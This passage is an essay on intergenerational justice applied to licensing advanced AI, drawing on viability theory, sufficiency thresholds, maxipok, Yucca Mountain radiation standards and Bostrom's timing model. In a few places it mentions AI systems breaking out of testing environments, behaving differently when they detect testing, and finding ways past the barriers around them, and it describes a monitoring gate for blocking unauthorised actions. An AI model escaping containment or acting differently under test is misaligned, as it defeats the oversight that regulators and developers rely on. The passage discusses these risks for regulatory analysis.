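Martinet and Doyen (2007), in *Sustainability of an economy with an exhaustible resource*, apply this idea to an economy that uses up a natural resource. They require a guaranteed level of consumption and a preserved stock of the resource at all times, then work out which states of the economy and which policies can satisfy both. They find that society has some flexibility, since it need not keep consumption constant, as on Solow's maximin path, or follow Hartwick's rule of investing all profits from the resource in other capital.

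The highest floor a society can guarantee depends on what it has inherited. *Growth and Long-Run Sustainability* defines the maximin value of an economy as the highest level of utility it can sustain forever from its present state. For a village with 80 sacks, that level is 40 sacks a season. If people eat only 30 this season, they will have 100 sacks in the next and can sustain 50 from then on. A poor society may therefore have to start with a low floor and raise it.

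Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, add chance. They work backwards from the last period to find V, the best available chance of staying within the limits from each state onwards. In the last period, V is 1 for an acceptable state and 0 for any other. In earlier periods,

V(now) = the highest expected V(next period) that any available action offers,

provided that the present state is acceptable, and otherwise V is 0. A starting point passes the floor rule if its V is at least 1 − ε. If the risk limit is strict enough, no starting point may pass.

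In Doyen and De Lara's example, a number has to stay at −1, 0 or 1. Each period, a controller must move it up or down by one, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a shock pushes it up by one more and a 1 per cent chance that a shock pushes it down by one. When the number is at 0, the controller has to move it to an edge, where a shock in the same direction would push it out. They give a 67 per cent chance that the number stays within its limits for 40 periods, although their stated equations imply about 82 per cent. On either figure, even the best controller would exceed a 5 per cent limit on the risk of leaving this range.

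A government could not do this calculation for AI, because nobody can list all the states society might be in, let alone estimate the probability of moving between them. But it can ask whether its decision leaves later people some way of staying above the floor if things go badly. A permit might fail this test even if everyone alive when the government grants it stays comfortable for life.

### What the floor should measure

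A floor of 45 is of little use until someone decides what it measures. In *Basic Needs and Sufficiency*, Meyer and Pölzler (2022) propose basic needs as the measure. They hold that the present generation ought to enable later people to meet needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. They claim that needs are universal and objective, among other advantages. People in 2300 will need water whatever else they want, and one can judge whether they have enough without knowing their tastes.

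Basing the threshold on needs also helps answer the charge that any threshold is arbitrary. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that nothing important changes when someone's welfare rises from just below a threshold to just above it. Meyer and Roser reply, in what they admit is only a sketch, that someone who lacks what he needs is badly off, while someone who lacks only what he would like may be doing well. This is a reason to put the threshold near the point where people's needs are met, though it doesn't justify choosing a welfare level of 45 over 44.

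The main weakness of a needs-based floor is that a dictatorship could meet it. A regime might use AI to meet everybody's bodily needs, including food, housing and medical care, while making itself impossible to remove.

Rawls would make just institutions the minimum. In *Climate Change and Future Generations*, Piroli and Ali develop this into a duty to leave later people the conditions in which such institutions can survive. They want above all to prevent what the political theorist Ross Mittiga calls a political catastrophe, a scarcity so extreme that people can meet their own basic needs only by stopping others from meeting theirs. They also warn of political tipping points, beyond which the damage to cooperation and democratic government may be irreversible. They think this duty more easily avoids the non-identity problem because it concerns institutions rather than particular people.

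Piroli and Ali admit that the minimum is hard to set. One set too high is utopian, while living people can meet one set too low with hardly any effort. A minimum defined by institutions may also miss individual misery, since a country can have fair courts and elections and still leave some people in terrible pain.

A minimum defined by people's real opportunities would cover both concerns, because it depends on what people are able to do, including eating well and taking part in politics. People who lacked these opportunities would also count as deprived even if a regime had trained them to be content. But as Meyer and Roser point out, what such a standard requires depends on social and economic conditions. For example, a person without a telephone can hardly find work in some cities today, and nobody setting a minimum in 1850 could have known that.

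We can set the floor without listing needs or opportunities by saying that later people have enough if they are as well off as we are. Meyer and Roser object that this makes the floor depend on how well off the living happen to be. If people today were at a welfare level of 20, every later generation could stay at 20, and the living could have no duty to save. If people today were at 90, a fall to 85 would breach the floor even if nobody lacked anything important. Requiring only that later people be equal to their own contemporaries would be worse still, because a future in which everyone was equally miserable would meet that standard.

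For AI, the best minimum probably covers both basic needs and institutions that let people change how they live. Both are needed because a dictatorship could keep people comfortable, and some people might still live in misery under such institutions. The minimum should not be too detailed. Timmer quotes the philosopher Daniel Petz's warning that a threshold has to be valid for different generations, and that uncertainty about their interests limits how specific it can be.

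Each added requirement also makes the floor harder to meet. Long and Martinet's *How to Take Rights Seriously* compares paths of economic development by both their guaranteed thresholds and their welfare. A society could use a similar criterion to weigh a higher floor against the growth it would have to give up.

### If nobody can know the right level

In *The Threshold Problem in Intergenerational Justice*, Hendlin (2014) argues that living people cannot know what will be enough for later people. He imagines generations that each trade some natural wealth for technology. The second generation is glad to have inherited the results of this trade and repeats it. By the fourth, ecosystems may have deteriorated so much that the technology no longer makes up for the loss, so people who keep making the trade leave their successors worse off. He adds that people who aim for the bare minimum will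 miss it if anything goes wrong.

Hendlin suggests aiming above the minimum, but he thinks even a generous margin is inadequate because circumstances and needs change. He wants people to keep updating their idea of what justice requires and to concentrate on reducing known harms, starting with the most threatening.

The floor rule can allow for much of this by treating the floor as uncertain. Suppose the best guess is 45, but there is a 10 per cent chance that later people will need 55. Hold leaves them at 50, so it has a 10 per cent chance of leaving them below the real floor and fails the 5 per cent limit. Steady leaves them at 60 and 70, so it still passes. In this example, uncertainty about what later people will need is a reason to save more for them.

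Hendlin's own view includes some thresholds. He accepts that there is good reason to think people will always have bodily needs. He also suggests limits, such as using renewable resources no faster than they regrow, and concedes that these are thresholds. His objection is therefore strongest against a floor that later people cannot revise.

The floor could protect later people's power to revise it, perhaps by requiring that they be able to change their laws, replace whoever controls the most powerful AI systems, and withdraw a system that harms them. Schuppert similarly argues in *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs* that each need should come with a range of possible ways to satisfy it, so that later people can choose. If one company's AI ran every hospital, all patients might get good treatment but have nowhere else to go if the system began to fail. Hendlin himself criticises introducing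 technologies "without any knowledge of an off switch" when people already know those technologies will cause problems.

The power to correct mistakes helps only if people notice a mistake while they can still undo it, so it offers no protection against a sudden existential catastrophe. One generation could also use this power to lower the minimum level of welfare for the next.

### Repairing the rule

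Like maximin, the simple rule does not account for extinction. If Fast's bad outcome left the first generation without descendants, no later generation would be below 45, so the rule would permit Fast. A developer could therefore make a forbidden option permissible by changing its worst outcome from misery to extinction.

The government therefore needs to require survival as well as the welfare floor. It could require a probability of at least 1 − ε that humanity survives and every later generation stays above the floor. A single limit on the combined risk is safer than a separate limit on each. If Fast had a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction and another 4 per cent chance of causing misery, it would pass two separate 5 per cent limits despite an 8 per cent total chance of disaster.

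The survival condition has to cover a stated period, because humanity will not last forever. It should perhaps also make an exception for extinction that everybody freely chooses; otherwise a government might feel entitled to make people have children. Population size can enter the calculation too. In a growth model by Bonneuil and Boucekkine (2009), a viable path covers reproduction as well as capital and consumption. The model has limits on consumption and wealth, and a planner could add a limit on population.

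If ε is zero, no option passes, because even under Hold a pandemic or an asteroid might push later people below the floor. Doyen and De Lara allow some risk for a similar reason, since there might be no plan that withstands every conceivable extreme event. Türk's demand for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI would, if read literally, set ε at zero and rule out both granting and refusing the permit.

A positive limit may still be too strict. If later people have a 17 per cent chance of falling below the floor whatever the government does about the permit, every option fails a 5 per cent limit. The rule should therefore limit how much risk an option adds:

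P(breach with the option) − P(breach without it) ≤ ε.

If the permit raised the chance of a breach from 17 to 19 per cent, it would add two percentage points and pass. But 20 such permits could together add as much as 40 points, so the government would need to limit the total risk they add. Since risks also accumulate over many generations, each generation should use only a small part of the risk that later people can bear.

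If the limit applies only to the risk a system adds, it depends on what would happen without that system. A developer may say that its system adds no risk because a rival would build the same thing anyway. If every developer says this, each could be right about its own system even though together they create all the danger. A government can avoid this problem for companies under its control by comparing a world in which it permits all such systems with one in which it permits none. It is harder to know what to do about rivals abroad, because a refusal at home may not stop them.

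Doing nothing may also be the more dangerous choice. Stelzer (2018), in *Climate Change Induced Risk Imposition*, finds a risk-averse sufficiency view promising but thinks it leads to problems. His example is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying could harm later people, but so could the warming it is meant to prevent. If every option exceeds the limit, it is reasonable to choose the one with the best chance of keeping people above the floor. Doyen and De Lara's V measures that chance.

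### Whether the floor should always come first

Suppose one option has a 4.9 per cent chance of breaching the floor and another has a 5.1 per cent chance but would also cure most diseases. The rule excludes the second option however valuable the cures are. It also ranks the first option no higher if its risk falls from 4.9 per cent to one in a million.

Timmer discusses a similar objection, that giving absolute priority to people below a threshold would sacrifice enormous benefits to others for a tiny improvement to the lives of those below it. If their priority is only strong, however, enough small luxuries for rich people can outweigh severe deprivation, as under ordinary prioritarianism.

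Timmer's solution uses two thresholds. In his example, people below 10 are deprived and people at 100 or above are affluent.

| Distribution | One person in one generation | Billions of people in another |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10,000 |
| C | 10 | 100 |

Timmer ranks B above A, because raising billions of people from 10 to 100 justifies leaving one person slightly deprived. He ranks C above B, because enriching people who are already affluent cannot justify any deprivation. He accepts the odd consequence that a person at 9 has absolute priority over someone at 101 but not over someone at 99.

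One way to apply this to the permit is to suppose that affluence begins at 80, that welfare above 80 adds nothing, and that each unit below 45 counts double. A welfare of 10 then counts as 45 − (2 × 35) = −25, so Fast is worth (0.8 × 80) + (0.2 × −25) = 59 for each later generation. Adding the first generation's 55 to 59 for each of the two later generations gives 173, just below Steady's 178. If units below 45 did not count double, Fast would total 187 and exceed Steady's total.

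Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* for giving more weight to a policy's worse possible consequences while still giving some weight to the better ones. Fast guarantees a total of 75 and offers an 80 per cent chance of another 170. If a cautious government multiplied the 170 by 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would value Fast at 160 and choose Steady. It would choose Fast if the multiplier were above about 0.61.

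These methods avoid the sudden jump at 5 per cent, but with some of them a developer could win approval for a dangerous system by promising large enough benefits. A firm limit prevents this. Laws often set firm limits, such as the one on alcohol in a driver's blood, partly because people could more easily evade a rule that depended on the benefits of each journey. A sensible compromise is to keep a firm limit on added risk and give extra weight to bad outcomes when comparing the options that meet it. The government would then prefer a risk of one in a million to one of 4.9 per cent, other things being equal.

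Absolute priority can also threaten liberty. Mittiga argues that if a society faces catastrophe, its government may have to put safety before democratic procedures and some individual rights. Piroli and Ali reply that this opens the way to authoritarian rule, because a government can nearly always say that people are not yet safe enough. They think democracies can justify emergency measures without ranking safety above liberty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, governments balanced one basic right against another when they restricted freedom of movement to protect the right to health.

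The same danger exists with AI. A government might claim that permanently monitoring every programmer slightly reduces the chance that future welfare will fall below the minimum. But if the minimum includes people's power to change their institutions, surveillance that destroyed this power would itself push people below it.

### Comparison with maxipok

Nick Bostrom's *maxipok* is a rule of thumb for people who want to do the most good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok therefore always favours the option with the lowest risk, whereas the floor rule allows any option whose risk is low enough.

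If Fast's bad outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, Hold and Steady are both better than Fast under maxipok, but neither is better than the other. Suppose instead that Steady carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and Hold carries none. Hold is then the better option under maxipok, even though Steady would very probably leave later people much better off. With a 5 per cent limit, the floor rule would permit both, and a government that adds up welfare would choose Steady.

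Forethought criticises maxipok for a similar reason. It divides the benefit of an action into a part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe and a part that comes from making a surviving future better or worse:

Change in expected value = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. P′ and K′ are their values after the action. For the authoritarian world government that would end a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the first part is 1 and the second is −5 if K is 100. Only the first part counts under maxipok, so people following it would choose the world government.

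Maxipok would work well if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless, and people could change only the chances of getting one or the other. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible one over time. Forethought doubts this because a permanent dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid finding out. The resulting future could be almost anywhere between terrible and excellent.

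The floor rule avoids this criticism only if its risk limit is not too strict. With a limit of 5 per cent on total risk, the government can refuse the world government and accept the 1 per cent risk of extinction. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, refusing exceeds the limit, and the rule requires the world government, just as maxipok does. If authoritarian control also breaches the floor, neither option meets the 0.5 per cent limit. The government would then need the fallback of choosing the option most likely to meet the floor, which would be to refuse.

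### What a developer would have to show

To satisfy the revised rule, a developer would have to show that its system adds little to the chance of extinction or of future people falling below the minimum level of welfare. The evidence required at each stage would depend on what people could still undo.

The first assessment should come before training. The breakouts of 2026 happened in testing environments, so a system can be dangerous before any customer uses it. The developer should show that the system cannot leave the computers it runs on, and say in advance which abilities would lead the developer to stop training.

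Before release, the developer could add test results, but these alone cannot establish that the risk is very low. If a system passes all of 30,000 independent tests, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 tests. At that rate, a system with millions of users might still fail hundreds of times a day. The result applies to real use only if the tests resemble it, and a system that can detect testing may behave differently in real use.

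The developer would therefore also have to show that a failure would probably not become a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure and, if it happened, a 5 per cent chance that people could not contain it. The added risk of catastrophe is then 0.1 per cent, plus an allowance for mistakes in the estimates. Evidence about containment should include practice. Hospitals that depend on the system, for example, should have spent some time working without it.

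In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) proposes a two-step test for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Much like the floor rule, the test first excludes uses that violate minimum rights and then compares the rest. Ahn also describes a safeguard in which an independent monitor checks a system's attempted actions, a gate blocks unauthorised ones, and a person must approve any restart. Ahn has not built or tested this safeguard, and warns against treating a designer's intentions as evidence of what a system does. A regulator applying the floor rule should also keep the two separate.

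A company that sells access to a model can begin with a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw the model if the estimated risk rises. It would have to reassess the risk whenever the model gained a new ability or many more people came to depend on it. The company should have much stronger evidence before it publishes the weights, and that evidence should cover the risk from changes other people make to the copies.

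Technical tests provide little evidence about lock-in of power, so the developer would also have to show who will control the system and how others could take that control away. The developer cannot show on its own that the total risk is acceptable, because this depends on what other developers do. The government has to add up the risks and decide how much of the allowance is left.

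## Nuclear waste, where limits for unborn people are already law

American law sets a numerical limit on harm to people who may live up to a million years from now. The limit applies to Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert where the federal government planned to bury up to 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste, mostly spent fuel from power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the limit, the Department of Energy would build the repository, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would decide whether to license it. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the project lost its funding a few years later and the repository has never opened. The limit is still in force. Like the welfare floor, it fixes a level of protection in advance and requires the builder to show that the project will meet it.

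### The standard and the person it protects

The *Individual-Protection Standard* in the Code of Federal Regulations (Title 40, Part 197) requires the department to show a "reasonable expectation" that one imagined person will receive no more than a stated annual dose of radiation from the undisturbed repository. The dose is measured in millirem, a unit that accounts for radiation's effect on the body. An average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources such as radon.

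| Time after the repository closes | Yearly limit | Yearly risk of fatal cancer at the limit | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 millirem | About 9 in a million | 0.06% |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirem | About 58 in a million | 0.4% |

The EPA gives the yearly risk for 100 millirem, and the other risks assume that harm is proportional to dose.

The regulations call the imagined person the "reasonably maximally exposed individual". This person lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside a controlled zone around the repository and drinks two litres a day from a well there. Their diet and way of life match the average for people who now live in Amargosa Valley, a nearby farming town.

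The EPA placed this person about 18 kilometres south of the repository, in the direction the groundwater flows. Water closer to the repository could be more contaminated, but it is so deep that people would probably pump it only for household use. At 18 kilometres they could also irrigate crops with it and eat them, so their total dose would be higher. Nevada argued that people might well farm closer in. A federal court sided with the EPA, which had evidence that pumping irrigation water from more than 300 feet down costs more than the water is worth.

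The department must allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate, but it must assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they are. So nobody has to guess whether people in 50,000 years will have cured cancer or left Nevada. The assumption is certainly false, but it stops a builder from passing the test by predicting a convenient future. The standard also protects whoever lives above the contaminated water, so it can be applied without knowing who will be born.

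The imagined person eats an average diet, so someone who ate only home-grown vegetables could receive a larger dose. The limit is also the same whether ten people or ten thousand live above the contaminated water.

A separate standard covers the possibility that people will drill into the waste, perhaps because they have forgotten it is there. The department must show that even then, the imagined person's radiation dose would stay within a limit.

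### The case against the 10,000-year cut-off

The EPA's original 2001 standard set no dose limit after 10,000 years. For the period beyond that, the Department of Energy only had to calculate the highest dose and publish it. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on their challenge in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004).

People in the distant future could not sue, so the groups relied on a living neighbour, Ed Goedhart, whose home was 18 miles from the mountain. The court accepted that radiation might not reach his community for thousands of years, but held that living near the planned burial site was enough harm to support the lawsuit.

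The case depended on a 1992 law in which Congress told the EPA to base its standard on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy found that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and that scientists could assess most of the geology for about a million years. It recommended applying the limit at the time of greatest risk and saw no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The EPA replied that longer projections were too unreliable for regulation and that many other countries used 10,000 years. The D.C. Circuit struck down the cut-off, ruling that the EPA had rejected the Academy's advice outright.

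The ruling did not give later generations a right to equal protection. The court said Congress could authorise a departure from the Academy's advice, so a new law could bring the cut-off back. Both sides claimed success. Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* reports that the energy secretary was pleased that the court had let the choice of site stand, while Nevada's attorney general said the project was "stopped in its tracks".

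The cut-off would have allowed a repository whose containers lasted 11,000 years and then failed badly. This closely resembles Parfit's Risky Policy, in which buried waste is safe for centuries and then kills thousands.

### Why the later limit is looser

In 2005 the EPA proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year after the first 10,000 years, based on the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado. Most commenters opposed it, some because they thought it unfair to future generations. The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered the limit to 100 millirem.

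The EPA defends the difference between the 15- and 100-millirem limits partly by citing uncertainty. Its analysts modelled a repository that would just meet the 15-millirem limit at 10,000 years. The gap between the low and high dose estimates had grown about a hundredfold by the time of the highest dose. The agency concluded that such a model cannot meaningfully distinguish small differences in dose that far ahead.

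This is a good reason not to take the projections literally, but it does little to justify a looser limit, just as doubt about how much weight an old bridge can bear does little to justify letting heavier lorries cross it.

The agency's better argument is that 100 millirem is the limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for the public today. People in the far future would then have the protection that living people already accept. But the commission's limit covers all artificial sources together, except medical treatment and a few other sources. The EPA allots all of it to Yucca Mountain because there are no other significant sources nearby, which may not be true in 50,000 years. The agency also points out that American rules already let a single licensed operation expose the public to 100 millirem, although some types of plant face stricter limits.

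The EPA also says there is no consensus on what people owe to distant generations or for how long. The Academy had written that one way to be fair was to keep later risks no higher than the risks people would accept today, but that choosing between this and other ways was "a matter for social judgment".

Even so, the standard treats later people far more equally than ordinary discounting does. The limit loosens by a factor of less than seven after 10,000 years. At Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a harm 10,000 years away would count for about 1/22,000 as much as the same harm today.

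How the commission would judge compliance matters as much as the limit. The EPA first proposed comparing the median projection with the later limit of 100 millirem, but changed the measure to the mean. Suppose that 90 of 100 simulations give a dose of 10 millirem and the other ten give 1,000. The repository would pass on the median, which is 10, but fail on the mean, which is 109. If only five simulations gave 1,000, the mean would be 59.5 and the repository would pass, despite a one-in-twenty chance of ten times the permitted dose. A rule that limited the probability of exceeding 100 millirem could exclude that repository.

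### What the international principles require

In 1989 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was preparing principles for burying the most radioactive waste. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1989), future risks should be no greater than would be acceptable today, and later generations should not have to do anything to protect themselves.

The *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997) put similar ideas into a treaty. States must aim to avoid imposing undue burdens on later generations, and must strive to avoid actions whose reasonably predictable effects on those generations would be greater than those permitted for the present one. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists 93 parties to the convention. A duty to "strive" or "aim" is much weaker than a dose limit, and a state could breach it without anyone being able to say exactly when.

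According to a draft IAEA guide, avoiding undue burdens means that the generations producing the waste must find and apply safe, practicable ways to manage it. A country that stored its waste in a shed and left later generations to find a burial site would not meet this requirement, even if the shed never leaked.

*Ethical Theory Versus Unethical Practice* accuses the IAEA and the radiological commission of supporting practices that discriminate against later generations, despite their stated principles. The commission answers, in a passage the EPA quotes, that accepting higher calculated doses in the distant future allows for uncertainty and does not reduce protection. That may be fair if a repository only appears to exceed the limit because the model is poor, but it does not help people who actually receive the higher dose.

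### Sealing the waste or keeping it within reach

A sealed repository protects later people even if they forget about it, but it makes the waste hard to recover. If engineers leave the tunnels open, later people can repair a leaking container, use a better method of disposal or recover uranium and plutonium for fuel. But they also have to guard the site, and somebody might steal the plutonium for a weapon.

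Many countries compromise by keeping buried waste retrievable for a time. American rules require a design that lets people start retrieving the waste at any time up to 50 years after burial begins. A 2006 French law requires a deep repository to remain reversible for at least a century.

How long to wait before sealing a repository depends largely on how long one expects competent institutions to last. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a collapse that leaves an open repository unguarded, the chance is about 5 per cent over 50 years and 26 per cent over 300. Most early construction faults would probably show up in the first few decades, so a short delay preserves much of the freedom to correct mistakes without relying on guards for centuries. It would not help people who find a better use for the waste in 500 years, though they could still dig it up at great expense.

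In "Bequeathing Hazards" (1999), the American philosopher Henry Shue distinguishes future people's rights to physical security from their rights to property, which offers a way to rank these interests. On his view, leaving people richer does not make it acceptable to endanger their bodies. The chance to recover fuel would then be a poor reason to leave plutonium where thieves can reach it, but the chance to repair a leak would be a much better one because repairs also protect people's security.

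Shue (2010) argues in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* that people who keep making the climate worse are inflicting danger on later generations, not merely failing to protect them. He describes those later generations as people "who are vulnerable to us and to whom we are invulnerable". A generation that buries nuclear waste badly likewise inflicts danger on people who cannot harm it in return.

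A right to be free of inflicted danger, taken strictly, would forbid almost everything, since even a dose of 15 millirem carries some risk. Shue's argument therefore needs a threshold below which a danger is too small to violate anyone's rights. A dose limit provides one, but the argument alone does not show whether the limit should be 15 or 100 millirem.

### How much of this applies to AI

The EPA warns that its standard responds to unique circumstances and is not a precedent for other kinds of regulation. That caution is justified for AI, because some of the standard's most important assumptions do not hold there.

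Physicists understand how nuclear waste decays. Iodine-129, one of the substances meant for Yucca Mountain, has a half-life of 17 million years. Engineers can corrode samples of the containers in a laboratory, and geologists can study how the rock has behaved over the past two million years. Their projections are still very uncertain, but they know roughly which processes to model. With advanced AI, people disagree about which processes could cause a catastrophe. If AI regulators copied the EPA and loosened the limit as uncertainty grew, they would allow more risk from the systems they understood least.

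A repository also stays in one place under one owner. If waste leaks, it usually becomes more dilute as it spreads, but every copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. The closest equivalent to the controlled zone is the set of computers a developer uses to run its model. The comparison is therefore fairly good for a model that stays on those computers and poor for one whose weights anyone can download.

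Unlike nuclear waste, an AI system may react to the barriers around it by finding a way past them, and it may behave differently during a test. Regulators can model human interference with a waste repository as people occasionally drilling into it by mistake, but many people will deliberately look for harmful uses of an AI system.

The assumption that society stays the same is even harder to transfer to AI. It works for waste because radiation reaches people through rock and water whatever their government is like. AI would do much of its good and harm by changing jobs, governments and technology, so a test that held these constant would leave out those effects.

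Regulators have no AI equivalent of the well-drinker in Amargosa Valley, but they could invent one. She might live in a town where a single company's AI system runs the hospital, the water supply and the benefits office, and be too poor to move. Regulators could then require a developer to show that she would still get water and medical care if the system failed for a month, and that voters could replace the company. This would make a vague duty to future people much easier to test.

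A limit on risk per person would not address extinction, and it would not show how many people would suffer at once. A leak at Yucca Mountain would mainly affect one valley, while the failure of a widely used AI system could affect every town on the same day. An AI standard would also need a limit on the total chance of catastrophe.

The principle that later people should not have to protect themselves applies more directly. A sealed waste repository should keep working after everyone has forgotten it. A published method of altering viruses does not meet this standard, because every later generation would have to monitor its laboratories.

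The division of labour in nuclear waste regulation is the part that applies best to AI. At Yucca Mountain, one agency sets the limit, the builder has to supply the evidence, and a different agency judges it. The 2004 case adds a reason to base the assessment period on when the danger is greatest rather than on when the permit expires. An AI developer that assessed only the first year after release could miss later years, when people depended on the system and could no longer turn it off.

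## Precaution and the cost of delay

Nobody can yet calculate the risk from advanced AI as confidently as engineers at Yucca Mountain could calculate a radiation dose, so a government deciding on the AI permit may have to choose without a probability it trusts. Some philosophers and lawyers think this ignorance is itself a reason for restraint, while their opponents reply that people also die while governments wait.

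### When it is reasonable to prepare for the worst

Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, was reasonable under three conditions: the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee herself, and faces alternatives with outcomes she could hardly accept. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner proposes maximin as a precautionary rule for decisions that meet all three conditions. He adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that nobody can block a vaccine just by imagining a terrible harm it might cause.

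Suppose a hiker lost in fog can spend the night in a dry hut or follow a path to her hotel that may run along a cliff. She should stay in the hut, because she has no idea how likely a fall is, a fall would kill her, and the hotel would be only a little nicer. But if her companion is having a heart attack, staying no longer guarantees an acceptable outcome, and the rule doesn't apply.

AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. The estimates described earlier include a survey median of 5 per cent and Tegmark's 90 per cent. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh 2025) describes a proposal for better estimates, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then consider four ways in which humanity might be saved. The result still depends heavily on the inputs. If the four fail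 independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 6 per cent when each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and about 41 per cent when each has an 80 per cent chance.

For a utilitarian, the lack of a reliable figure for the chance of ruin is a problem only if the plausible range includes figures that would change her decision. She would prefer Fast to Steady at any chance below about 39 per cent, so if she knew that the chance lay between 1 and 30 per cent, she would not need to know more.

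Whether the possible gains are small depends on who would receive them. People born in 2200 into a comfortable society with just institutions might care little about being richer still, as Rawls thought, but a woman who will die next year without a cure has no acceptable minimum to protect. The case for precaution also requires that refusing the permit guarantee the minimum, which it can't do if a pandemic might strike that the AI system would have stopped.

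People could hardly accept extinction or permanent dictatorship, and the UN panel's warning makes it difficult to call either outcome unrealistic. Of the three options in the example, only Fast has an outcome anywhere near as bad. So if nobody trusts the 20 per cent figure and people care little about the extra gains, Gardiner's principle gives the government a reason to reject Fast. Unlike plain maximin, which would require Hold, it gives no reason to prefer Hold to Steady, because the worst that Steady does is leave the first generation at 48 instead of 50.

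### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin makes people's choices depend on very unlikely dangers. In his example, a man in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for a much better one, with a small risk that the plane will crash. The worst outcome of flying is death and the worst outcome of staying is a dull job, so a man who followed maximin would stay however safe the flight was, and for the same reason he could never cross a road.

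Gardiner's conditions exclude this example, since people know roughly how often planes crash and the man cares a great deal about the better job. But Harsanyi also thinks that a rational person always has some estimate of how likely things are, even if only a hunch, and should act on it. If he is right, nobody ever meets the condition about probabilities.

Someone with no evidence about which outcome is likelier might treat them all as equally likely. She would then put the chance of ruin under Fast at a half, and Fast's expected total would be 160, below Steady's 178. But if she split the good outcome into a good one and a very good one with the same average as before, the chance of ruin would fall to a third and Fast's expected total would rise to about 188, above Steady's. A defender of Gardiner could fairly say that an estimate is not worth acting on if it depends on how finely one divides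 the outcomes.

Harsanyi's objection still has some force, because requiring outcomes to be realistic means excluding some dangers as too unlikely, which relies on a rough probability. If two regulators disagreed only about whether a one-in-10,000 danger is realistic, one would forbid the system and the other would ignore the danger. The risk limit in the floor rule creates the same abrupt cutoff, but that rule requires the government to state the number.

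### A precautionary duty in international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty of precaution over AI. They rely on the principle that a state should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. Governments have mostly invoked this principle for the environment and for potentially harmful technologies, but Druzin and colleagues contend that it is now a general principle of international law and covers existential risks. They combine it with the right to life, which in their view obliges states to protect people actively as well as not to kill them. On their argument, a state would have to act to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

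Existing rules contain nothing so direct. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to shut down some systems, but Druzin and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI addresses the risk of extinction. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

The claim that precaution is a general principle of law is the easiest step to dispute. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still disagree about its exact scope, and a state that wants to build AI quickly is unlikely to agree that it is already bound. The duty may also require little, since a state could pay for inspectors without delaying anything. The right to life most naturally belongs to people who are alive, so it helps later generations mainly because a measure that prevents everyone's death also lets humanity continue.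 A patient who needs a cure from the AI system could appeal to the same right to argue against delay.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case on the other side. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill the patient, who will otherwise die of his disease. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. He counts only the interests of people now alive.

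His first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years, which is roughly the gap between a worldwide life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. The average person would then live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

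(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97.1 per cent.

That figure depends on superintelligence stopping ageing. If it only lengthened the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent. It would rise to 66.7 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good.

People may be able to make the launch safer by waiting, though some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. On his assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

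p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 per cent. A launch that begins with a 50 per cent risk should then wait 9.4 years. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, without discounting and with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year.

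| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 20%, discounted | Starting risk 50% | 50%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
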